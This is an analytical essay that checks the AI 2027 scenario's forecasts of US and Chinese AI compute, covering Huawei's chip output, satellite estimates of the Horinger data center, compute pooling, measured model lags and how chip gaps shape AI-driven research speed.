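A week after *AI 2027* came out, Huawei announced the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its 910C chips so they can share memory and work on the same calculation. Nvidia's comparable system links 72 chips. Such systems matter for running large reasoning models quickly, and perhaps for training them. Critics of the scenario took the announcement as a reminder that Dean's supplement had almost nothing about China in its section on chip production. They thought the omission was hard to justify and made the forecast look careless.

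In the scenario, Huawei's chips supply more than half of the compute that China adds in the year to mid-2026. In its reply to critics, the AI Futures Project argued that Huawei's CloudMatrix needs about twice the wafer area and twice the memory area of Nvidia's system for the same performance. This might double the manufacturing cost, even with wafers from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and Chinese parts could raise it further. Chinese companies were also spending about a quarter as much as American ones, so at twice the cost they would get about an eighth of the compute.

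The critics had a good point about Huawei's engineering. Epoch says large systems are arguably where Huawei competes best with Nvidia, and Huawei plans to ship one with 8,192 chips by the end of 2026. But linking chips better doesn't increase the number Huawei can make. Parts for 1 million 910Cs are enough for about 2,600 CloudMatrix systems, which together have the rated processing power of about 300,000 B300s.

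It is also unclear how well the larger systems will work. Data traveling between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how serious this is. Huawei's software is another weakness. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

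The AI Futures Project was less accurate about which part would run short. Its reply is mostly about wafers, and it expected Huawei to rely on smuggled TSMC wafers while SMIC caught up. SMIC is now taking over die production, and HBM has become the main constraint. For the next year or two, stopping HBM smuggling would therefore probably reduce China's output more than stopping wafer smuggling.

### The Horinger data center

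Satellite images of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia provide a check on these estimates. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted the cooling units on its buildings and worked out how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. They inferred which chips were installed from Huawei's sales over time, assuming four months between sale and installation. Fan movement and water vapor above the cooling towers helped show which buildings were running.

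They estimate that Horinger has about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs in operation, which together provide 81,000 H100e of compute, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They found only two other AI data centers in China likely to match or slightly exceed it. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much compute.

The evidence for the chips is weaker than the evidence for the buildings, because outsiders can't see what is in the racks. But even the top of the interval for Horinger is about an eighth of Colossus 2's compute. In *AI 2027*, the CDZ has 2 million H100e by February 2027, about 25 times the estimate for Horinger.

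The campus is not growing quickly either. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 104,000 H100e by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. Only one more building was under construction in August 2026, although one report suggests the campus could eventually have up to 50.

### Energy

China can build power plants much faster than it can make AI chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy, and the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors. The AI Futures Project accepts that China has a big energy advantage but doesn't think it will matter by 2027 or 2028, because a country needs electricity only for the chips it has, and the project expects the United States to find enough for its own.

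The argument works well for China, where extra power plants would do little for AI developers until they had more chips. Horinger uses 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100e, or 2.1 kilowatts each, and at that rate Huawei's whole output for 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts. Cheap power does let Chinese developers use inefficient chips. The scenario's CDZ runs 2 million H100e on 2 gigawatts, and would need more than 4 gigawatts at Horinger's efficiency.

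The American half of the argument is less secure. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, which would need about 10 gigawatts of power by Dean's figures for the B200. If 72% of them go to the United States, in line with its share of compute sold since 2022, American data centers would need about 7 gigawatts for one year's Nvidia chips, plus more for Google's. That may be manageable for a year or two, but it will get harder if chip production keeps growing this fast. The authors acknowledge that their view of energy depends on their timeline, and that an intelligence explosion in the 2030s would favor China.

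### Why the date matters

The AI Futures Project thinks the date of Chinese chip independence depends on American policy. If enforcement of the export controls stays mediocre, it thinks China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, and it expects the American lead in AI to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. Strict enforcement that also covered chipmaking equipment and components could delay independence until the late 2030s, and the project expects the American lead would then last until 2035 or beyond.

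Epoch's forecasts make the first case look too favorable to China, at least if Chinese factories have to close the gap on their own. In an optimistic calculation, Epoch assumes that China's HBM production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, about a seventh of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. To erase the US lead by 2030, China would also need large imports, much better algorithms or stolen models.

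The forecasts become much less certain after 2030. Huawei plans to fit more transistors into a chip without EUV machines by stacking logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Its first AI chip with stacked dies is due in 2030, and the company hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer chip by 2031. Nvidia is likely to stack denser dies two years earlier, and Huawei hasn't shown that it can stack large, hot AI chips at an acceptable yield. But China might also have its own EUV machines sometime in the 2030s, and American data centers could be short of power by then.

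*AI 2027* puts China in a strong position if the intelligence explosion doesn't come until the 2030s. This matters because its authors' median estimates for AGI are later than 2027. A reader who finds the scenario plausible but too fast can't move every event back five years and keep the same US–China chip ratio.

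## National totals and the chips one project can use

The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies have five times as much compute as Chinese ones, yet it expects the leading American project of 2027 to have at most twice as much as its Chinese rival. The two ratios differ because of how much of each country's compute a single project can use.

### The pooling formula

A project's share of world compute is its country's share multiplied by the fraction of the country's compute that the project can use:

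project's share = national share × fraction pooled

In its reply to critics, the AI Futures Project gives China 15% of world compute and assumes it pools two-thirds of that in one project, which then has 10% of the world total. It gives the United States 75% of world compute and the leading US company 15 to 20%. The fivefold US lead between countries therefore shrinks to 1.5 to 2 times between projects.

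Pooling requires moving chips from other work to AI development, since much of a big internet company's compute runs the recommendation algorithms behind its feeds and ads. It also requires former competitors to use their chips for a single project. China was far from this when the scenario came out. The AI Futures Project estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute, compared with about 15% for Google and 5 to 10% for OpenAI.

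Dean's supplement gives inconsistent figures for how much of China's compute went to AGI development in late 2024. One passage gives 20% of the national total, or 3% of the world's compute, while a later passage gives 40% and 2%. The first pair is roughly right, since 20% of China's 14% share of world compute is 2.8%, whereas 40% would be 5.6%. The error doesn't change his forecast for the end of 2027, when China devotes 90% of a 13% share to AGI, or about 12% of the world's compute. It does affect how much of its compute China has to shift to AGI in three years, because the fraction must rise 4.5-fold from 20% but only a little more than double from 40%.

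### The Centralized Development Zone by date

In *AI 2027*, pooling begins in mid-2026 at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. At first the companies in the DeepCent-led collective share only ideas, because they are busy finishing their own work. By the end of the year they share model weights and divide jobs among their data centers, so one campus might train a model while another generates training data and a third runs experiments.

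| | Mid-2026 | February 2027 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in China (H100e) | 3 million | 5 million | 8.3 million |
| Compute at the CDZ (H100e) | site under construction | 2 million | 5 million |
| CDZ's share of China's compute | not given | 40% | 60% |
| CDZ's power draw | not given | 2 GW | 4 GW |
| Share of new chips going to the CDZ | over 80% | 80 to 90% | close to 100% |
| Share of China's compute working for DeepCent | almost 50% | not given | 75% |

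The scenario doesn't state the national totals for 2027, but they can be calculated from the site's compute and its share of the national total. In mid-2026 the other half of China's compute runs things like recommendation algorithms or sits in small, scattered clusters. Some new chips also go elsewhere because companies had already ordered them for other purposes. By August 2027 the chips Beijing still leaves out are mainly those at sites without strong security, because it fears American cyberattacks.

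According to the main text, DeepCent is using "almost all" of China's compute by then. The AI Futures Project's own footnote puts 60% at the CDZ and another 15% elsewhere on lower-stakes work. That total of 75% would give DeepCent 7.5% of world compute, and OpenBrain's 20% would be 2.7 times as much. But the 20% also looks rounded up. Dean puts the leading company's average for that quarter at 12 million H100e, and 75% of China's 8.3 million is 6.2 million, so OpenBrain has 1.9 times DeepCent's compute, which supports the scenario's twofold gap even though its percentages are imprecise.

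The supply of chips is a bigger problem. The CDZ gains 3 million H100e in the six months to August 2027, about twice what China probably acquired in all of 2026.

### Merging American chips

By August 2027 the White House has a plan in case the American lead comes under threat. It would use the Defense Production Act to take data centers from OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%.

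American companies together have 70% of the world's AI compute, so the plan moves 30 of the 50 percentage points that OpenBrain doesn't already use. Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 suggests where those points might come from. It gives Google's AGI effort 16% of world compute, xAI 12%, Anthropic 11% and Meta's AGI effort 6%, a total of 45%. The government would have to take about two-thirds of that. *AI 2027* predicts a "political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resist, but says it might be possible to buy them off. In the slowdown ending, a merger of this kind restores OpenBrain's lead.

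The United States has much more compute left to pool than China does. Once DeepCent has most of China's chips, its compute can grow quickly only if China gets more chips. Washington could more than double OpenBrain's compute by pooling chips already in the United States.

### Ratios between leading projects

The table applies the formula to several cases. Where China doesn't pool its compute, the largest company is assumed to use a fifth of the national total. This is based on an estimate in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) that ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth of China's data center capacity. That capacity includes ordinary servers, so the estimate is only a rough guide to ByteDance's share of AI chips.

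| Case | American leader's share of world compute | Chinese leader's share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, August 2027 | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| *AI 2027*, after the American merger | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Forecast in the reply to critics | 15–20% | 10% | 1.5–2 |
| China has 5% of world compute and pools two-thirds | 10% | 3.3% | 3 |
| China has 10% and doesn't pool | 20% | 2% | 10 |

Whether China pools its chips in one project matters more to this comparison than most disputes about how many chips it has. Halving China's national share doubles the ratio of the American leader's compute to the Chinese leader's, while leaving China's chips scattered multiplies it by five. If the Chinese leader were DeepSeek, with 1% of world compute, the American leader would have 20 times as much.

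The AI Futures Project calls its assumptions conservative because they have the United States enforcing its export controls badly and barely centralizing, while China centralizes almost everything by 2027. It points out that relaxing any of these assumptions would widen the American lead. But the forecast also favors the United States by assuming that the leading American company grows to 15 to 20% of world compute. If that company stayed at 10%, a Chinese project with 10% would match it.

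Beijing also can't move rented chips to a secure domestic site. Without them, China's share of world compute is about 10% instead of 15%. To give DeepCent 10% of world compute at home, China would therefore have to pool every AI chip in the country, including those now used to serve ads.

### The cost of mixed, scattered chips

The formula treats pooled chips as if they worked together perfectly. When thousands of chips train one model, each does part of a calculation, then exchanges results with others before the next step. One slow chip or congested link can delay the rest. DeepCent's mixed fleet makes this worse because its chips are weaker, so it needs more of them for the same processing power, which adds traffic between chips.

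Most AI code relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which other makers' chips don't support, so DeepCent's training code is more complicated, slower and more likely to fail. Blablová and Rahman describe the software for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable, and expect Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

All this lowers utilization, the fraction of a chip's rated processing power that does useful work. Dean assumes about 40% for the leading company's training runs. If DeepCent managed only 30%, OpenBrain's twofold lead in chips would become a 2.7-fold lead in useful computation.

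"AI 2027" has DeepCent overcome most of this handicap in about a month, which seems optimistic. The scenario assumes that the fix is mostly a matter of effort and testing, which the stolen Agent-2 can supply in bulk. That is a good argument about software, where an AI can try a change, measure the speed and try again. It is weaker for networking, because connecting buildings also requires laying cable. DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei chips also suggests that the problems are hard to fix, although DeepSeek had nothing like Agent-2.

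The distance between sites is probably less of an obstacle. OpenBrain's cluster spans campuses across the United States, connected by billions of dollars' worth of fiber-optic cable. Training runs also take only 22% of the leading company's compute in Dean's breakdown for the third quarter of 2027. Most of the rest goes to generating training data, running experiments and serving customers, and smaller clusters can do much of that work separately. So DeepCent could make good use of scattered chips even if it couldn't train its largest model on them.

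### What the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates include both owned and rented chips, and cover research, training, and running models for customers.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of operating world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
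| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The shares are based on a world total of 16 million H100e, from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install, and the 16 million figure allows one quarter for installation. If installation took two quarters, the total would be about 12 million and OpenAI's share would be nearly 15%.

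OpenAI's figure is the best supported, because the company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. DeepMind's is much less certain. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with products such as recommendation systems. The company with the most chips may therefore not have the largest AI project.

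*AI 2027* was quite close in its forecast for the leading American company. It projected that OpenBrain would have 2.5 million H100e of compute and 2 gigawatts of power in late 2025. OpenAI had almost exactly that much power but about 30% less compute.

China had about 2 million H100e inside its borders at the end of 2025, or 1.6 million after allowing for the same installation delay. If China had pooled 75% of that in one project, the project would have had 1.2 million, about as much as Anthropic. OpenAI would have had only 1.4 times as much.

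That opportunity has been shrinking. In May 2026, Epoch AI thought OpenAI's compute was on course to grow roughly fourfold again that year, to about 7 million H100e by the end of 2026. China would have about 3.5 million by then if it added 1.5 million during the year. Even counting chips that aren't yet installed, 75% of China's total would be about 2.6 million, and OpenAI would have 2.7 times as much.

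American compute is also becoming more concentrated without any government order. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI gives a simple example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of world compute and grow a third faster than the world total. They double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Those growth rates are unlikely to last that long, but less extreme growth would be enough for the leader to reach OpenBrain's 20%.

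### Pooling in China by late 2026

By late 2026 there was no public evidence that China had begun a project like DeepCent's. China does have a national computing network, but it helps many customers find chips, whereas the CDZ takes chips from many owners and gives them to one project. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes an effort to "centrally pool the nation's computing resources" through a service platform that connects all 31 provincial-level regions. The platform is a marketplace where more than 200 providers offer computing services to over 10,000 business users.

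Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory, set out the network's timetable in July. In China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), he describes the pooling stage as about 70% complete, meaning that about 70% of the country's computing resources are in a database that updates in real time. Over the next five years, the network should start to coordinate jobs among selected participants, at first within companies or between firms that already cooperate. Moving work freely among providers could take one or two decades. The database might still speed up a later decision to pool, since officials would know where most of the computers were.

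Chinese companies are building separately. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that Z.ai has finished a site for domestic chips and switched on part of it. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on its own cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. DeepSeek's planned cluster of 160,000 Huawei chips would be more concentrated than either appears today, but it would take only about 9% of the compute Huawei is making in 2026. In the scenario, more than 80% of China's new chips are going to one place by 2026.

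Satellite images support this. Horinger has roughly 3% of the compute inside China and, by Cottier and Bye's estimate, 11% of Huawei's 910C chips. Horinger and the two other sites of similar size together probably have around a tenth of China's compute. Z.ai's site is hard to reconcile with these figures. At Horinger's efficiency, a full gigawatt would run nearly 500,000 H100e, six times what Horinger has, so if the report is right, most of the site is probably still empty.

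Outsiders know much less about how Chinese companies divide their chips than about how American companies do. Epoch AI's estimates of developers' compute include no Chinese company, and its *Methodology* (2026) assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. Chinese companies could be sharing existing data centers, as DeepCent's collective does in its early months, and satellite images would not show it, though a site as large as the CDZ would be far harder to hide.

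## Converting a chip gap into months behind

A chip ratio has to be converted into time before it can show how long a leader could afford to stop. While people still do most AI research, a simple formula gives a rough answer. Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor of g each year and the follower has 1/k as much. The leader had the follower's present amount t years ago, where gᵗ = k, so

t = ln(k) / ln(g)

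Dean expects the world's AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it to grow 1.5-fold a year, which makes g about 3.4. The last column of the table also includes better algorithms, assuming for illustration that new methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year and that both sides learn them at the same time. Effective compute then grows about tenfold a year (3.4 × 3).

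| Leader's compute advantage | Lag on compute alone | Lag with shared algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4 months | 2 months |
| 2 times | 7 months | 4 months |
| 5 times | 16 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 23 months | 12 months |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They account only for compute and shared methods, and they depend heavily on g. If the leader's compute grew only 2.25-fold a year, a twofold gap would mean a lag of 10 months on compute alone instead of 7.

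### The lags in *AI 2027*

In its reply to critics, the AI Futures Project expects China to stay three to six months behind through 2028, and the leading American project to have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one. A compute gap of that size would by itself put China four to seven months behind, so the two forecasts are consistent.

In the scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026, when its collective has almost half of China's 3 million H100e. OpenBrain had 2.5 million in late 2025 and would have about 4.6 million by mid-2026 if it grew at Dean's rate. That threefold gap puts DeepCent 11 months behind on compute alone, or 6 months behind if algorithms are shared. The scenario's figure is therefore reasonable if ideas spread quickly.

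The formula can't explain the two-month lag that the committee faces in October 2027, because by then DeepCent has stolen a model and AIs are doing most of the research.

### Measured lags

Researchers measure the real lag by comparing models' scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model's ECI score and calculated how long ago the best American score was last that low. The longest lag was 14 months, the time it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4.

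The US government's AI testing center, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them not public. It estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, using a statistical method from school exams.

Other measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI did this for early 2026, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a similar estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). These figures are a fair proxy for the national lag because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), uses two indexes to estimate the lag of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026.

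| Comparison | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI, ECI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
| Open and closed models, early 2026 | Epoch AI, ECI | 4 months on average |
| Open models and the frontier, 2026 | UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

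The choice of tests explains much of the spread. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 looked only two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported. V4 scored 96 to 97% on three math tests, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a non-public test of translating programs from one language to another. DeepSeek's technical paper gave a longer lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

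Public benchmarks may generally overstate the abilities of Chinese models. *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, by the blogger gleech, compared models' scores on a 2024 math test and an equally hard 2025 version. Chinese models lost 21% of their score on the newer questions, and Western models lost 10%. The result is suggestive at best (p = 0.09), but it is in the same direction as CAISI's.

Kimi K3 prompted much bolder claims. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the model with earlier estimates of a 6-to-12-month gap, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported an American analyst's view that China had caught up. The model took first place in front-end coding, the work of building the visible part of a website. But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* notes that it solved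 only about 39% of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, while some American models solve close to 90%. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) also found that it performed well below the newest American models on cyberattack tests.

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding tasks, which favors Kimi K3. The ECI is a better guide to general ability, though scaling01 had to calculate Kimi K3's score from early results. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi reached a similar estimate by judgment, putting the model at least four months behind and most likely six.

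The lag has probably grown since July. American models reached Kimi K3's estimated ECI score of 155.5 around February 2026, so Kimi K3 was about ten months behind by early December. China's overall lag is shorter if a newer Chinese model scores higher. In September, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, about 10 points above Kimi K3. According to Epoch AI, the best American score has been rising by 14 points a year, so that difference equals about nine months of progress. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

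### Why Chinese models are closer than their chips imply

The measured lags are much shorter than the compute gap between companies would suggest. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American labs have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). If progress depended only on compute, that gap would put China about two to four years behind.

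Training one good model takes a small share of a country's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the best Chinese models of late 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. About 4,000 H100s, or 0.2% of the compute inside China at the time, could do that in a month at 40% utilization. GPT-5 may have taken 16 times as many operations, which about 3% of China's compute could do in a month. This helps explain how Chinese companies have stayed an average of only seven months behind the frontier without pooling their compute.

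Followers also need less research because they know what works. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months of its release and with little public information.

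Scarcity may also have made Chinese developers more efficient. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the analyst Brendan Burke credits them with making attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others, about ten times more efficient. But Chinese companies mostly publish their models, so American companies can copy such methods. Epoch AI correctly argues that a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold when both sides use the same method, but the lag in months still shrinks, because shared progress lets the follower match the leader's past abilities sooner.

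Distillation, or training on a rival model's outputs, helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. If distillation cut the gap to threefold, the lag would be 11 months on compute alone and 6 months with shared algorithms, which is close to the lag researchers measure.

### What the measured lag leaves out

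Public tests can include only the models that companies let outsiders use. Some Anthropic staff gained access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 thinks American companies' longer safety testing could add about another month to the real lag. At the January conference that eWeek covered, Tang Jie, chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Zhipu, said the gap may be widening because American companies have many models they haven't released.

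A test score also doesn't measure how many experiments a company can run. AI companies use most of the compute they buy for experiments. Epoch AI found that even MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't removed that cost. Lin said that meeting daily demand already takes most of Alibaba's compute, while OpenAI and others put enormous amounts into next-generation research. A Chinese company might therefore match an American model from last winter and still be poorly placed to invent the next one.

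Benchmarks also don't measure how many users a company can serve. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Revenue exaggerates the difference in use, since Chinese models are cheaper. But Moonshot ran Kimi K3's benchmarks at maximum effort, which thezvi says typically takes far more text per answer than the American models use. The extra text matters little on a test, but a country that wants to run a million AI agents needs enough computing power to generate it for all of them.

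A follower's lag can also be measured in two ways, by how long ago the leader was where the follower is now or by how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. The second matters more to a leader thinking of stopping. On compute alone, it is ln(k) divided by the natural logarithm of the *follower's* annual growth factor. Compute inside China grew roughly 1.75-fold in 2026, from about 2 million to 3.5 million H100e. At that rate, a Chinese project with half the leader's compute would be 7 months behind by the first measure but would need 15 months to reach the leader's present level. It would get there sooner if it pooled more chips.

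scaling01 estimated both lags from test scores. Kimi K3 was about five months behind in July, but on Moonshot's own trend the company would match Mythos Preview only in late December, 8.6 months after its announcement. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave 11 months.

### Whether more researchers could make up for fewer chips

Critics of *AI 2027* also argued that it neglects China's researchers. China has four times as many people as the United States and graduates twice as many PhDs in science and engineering, so it might make up for the chip gap with better algorithms.

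The AI Futures Project replied that algorithmic secrets leak too easily for either country to get far ahead. Companies learn from rivals by reading their papers, talking to their models and hiring their staff. Stricter security would slow this, but the group thinks many researchers would quit if their employer moved them to a military base and took away their phones.

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States is ahead in algorithms if either country is, partly because it recruits from all over the world. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI's adjustment for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. One reader of the essay objected that news of deportations could persuade foreign researchers to go elsewhere. This is a weakness in the argument, because American immigration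 policy can change much faster than the number of chips.

The authors then suppose, for the sake of argument, that China has two to four times as many good researchers. In their model of AI research, 1,000 times as much talent, all of it as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold, because the researchers must wait for compute to test their ideas. They argue that a two- to fourfold advantage "barely even registers" on this scale.

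But their own numbers suggest that it would have a noticeable effect. If returns diminish at a steady rate, a 25-fold speedup from 1,000 times the talent means that speed is proportional to talent to the power 0.47. Doubling the number of researchers would then make progress 1.4 times as fast, and quadrupling it would make progress 1.9 times as fast. If compute has the remaining exponent, 0.53, a country with half its rival's compute and four times as many researchers would make algorithmic progress about 30% faster than its rival. With a tenth of the compute and the same advantage in researchers, it would progress only a little over half as fast.

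The paper also notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. If the exponents on compute and researchers matched their shares of spending, quadrupling the number of researchers would speed up research by only about 20%. That probably understates the value of researchers, because OpenAI uses much of its compute to serve customers rather than for research. Some of China's discoveries would also leak to American companies, which could use them on more chips.

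The reply is therefore convincing for the tenfold gap between today's companies but much weaker for the twofold gap in *AI 2027*. It also depends on China having the advantage in talent, which some Chinese experts doubt. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the world's leading AI company could be Chinese within three to five years. But he told the same January conference that Chinese researchers are better at getting the most out of a few chips than at taking the risks needed to find the next big idea.

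## How a chip lead becomes a research-speed lead once AI does the research

Once AIs do most of a company's research, the company needs chips both to run the AI researchers and to run the experiments that test their ideas. A company with half as many chips therefore has fewer researchers and runs fewer experiments, and hiring more people does little to make up for it. Successful experiments also yield better algorithms, which let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, who then find the next improvements sooner.

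### The compute budget of automated research

Dean forecast how the leading American company would divide its compute as AI took over its research. He calls these figures a best guess.

| Use of compute | 2024 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 4% | 14% | 35% |
| Generating synthetic training data | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Training runs | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 20% | 13% |
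| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| Monitoring AIs | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| **Average total (H100e)** | **250,000** | **7 million** | **15 million** |

The share of the budget that goes to experiments grows almost ninefold, and the compute for them grows more than 500-fold, from 10,000 to 5.25 million H100e. The share for running AI researchers stays at 6% throughout 2027, because running more of them would leave fewer chips for experiments.

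The 2024 column is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that AI companies use most of the compute they buy for experiments. Dean may have counted some of what Epoch calls experiments as training. But if experiments already take that much, real companies can't repeat OpenBrain's ninefold increase. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Further snapshots would show whether real budgets are changing as Dean expected.

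He also estimated how many AI researchers the 6% would support in each quarter of 2027. The last row assumes that OpenBrain keeps racing.

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second | Model size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion |

A token is a short piece of text, often a word, and Dean estimates that 230 tokens a second is a little over 20 times human thinking speed. Parameters are the weights in a model. During the year, better algorithms shrink the model to a fifth of its size while making its research much better, so the same chips can do more research. The story in *AI 2027* has fewer copies than the supplement, with OpenBrain running 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at 30 times human speed in March and 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at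 50 times human speed in September.

A company can run fewer copies of an AI to make each one faster, but their total output falls sharply. Dean calculates that a set of specialized chips with the processing power of 100,000 H100s could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The faster setting produces only about 7% as much text in total.

With half of OpenBrain's chips, DeepCent could therefore run half as many AIs at the same speed. In practice its AIs would probably be slower too, because Dean's speeds depend on specialized chips made with TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which DeepCent can't use and SMIC can't match.

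### What the progress multiplier measures

*AI 2027* summarizes the effect of this AI labor with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a company makes algorithmic progress with AI's help than it would without it. With a multiplier of 10, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one month as it would in ten months without AI. The multiplier already includes the effect of time the AIs spend waiting for experiments.

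The multiplier excludes progress from training on more chips. The AI Futures Project attributes about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute, so it estimates that a multiplier of 4 roughly doubles the overall pace of progress. A simple average gives 2.5, since half of the progress is four times as fast and the rest is no faster.

The multiplier also can't show which of two companies is faster, because it compares each company only with itself. For that, one also needs to know how fast each would be without AI:

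speed ratio = (multiplier of A ÷ multiplier of B) × (A's speed without AI ÷ B's speed without AI)

Two companies could both have a multiplier of 10 while one does research twice as fast as the other, because its extra chips for experiments would have made it twice as fast even without the multiplier.

### The compute bottleneck

Agent-4's 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed do as much thinking as 15 million people, about 5,000 times OpenBrain's staff in early 2026. Yet they speed up algorithmic progress only 50-fold, because OpenBrain doesn't have enough compute for all their experiments. The authors estimate that a thousand times as many top human researchers would make progress 25 times as fast. Both figures imply about the same diminishing returns, with speed rising as labor to a power of a little under 0.5.

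Economists describe such limits with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for research effort F:

F = (γKʳ + (1 − γ)Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

K is compute for experiments, L is research labor from people and AIs, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually stops extra labor from helping, while if σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for any shortage. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

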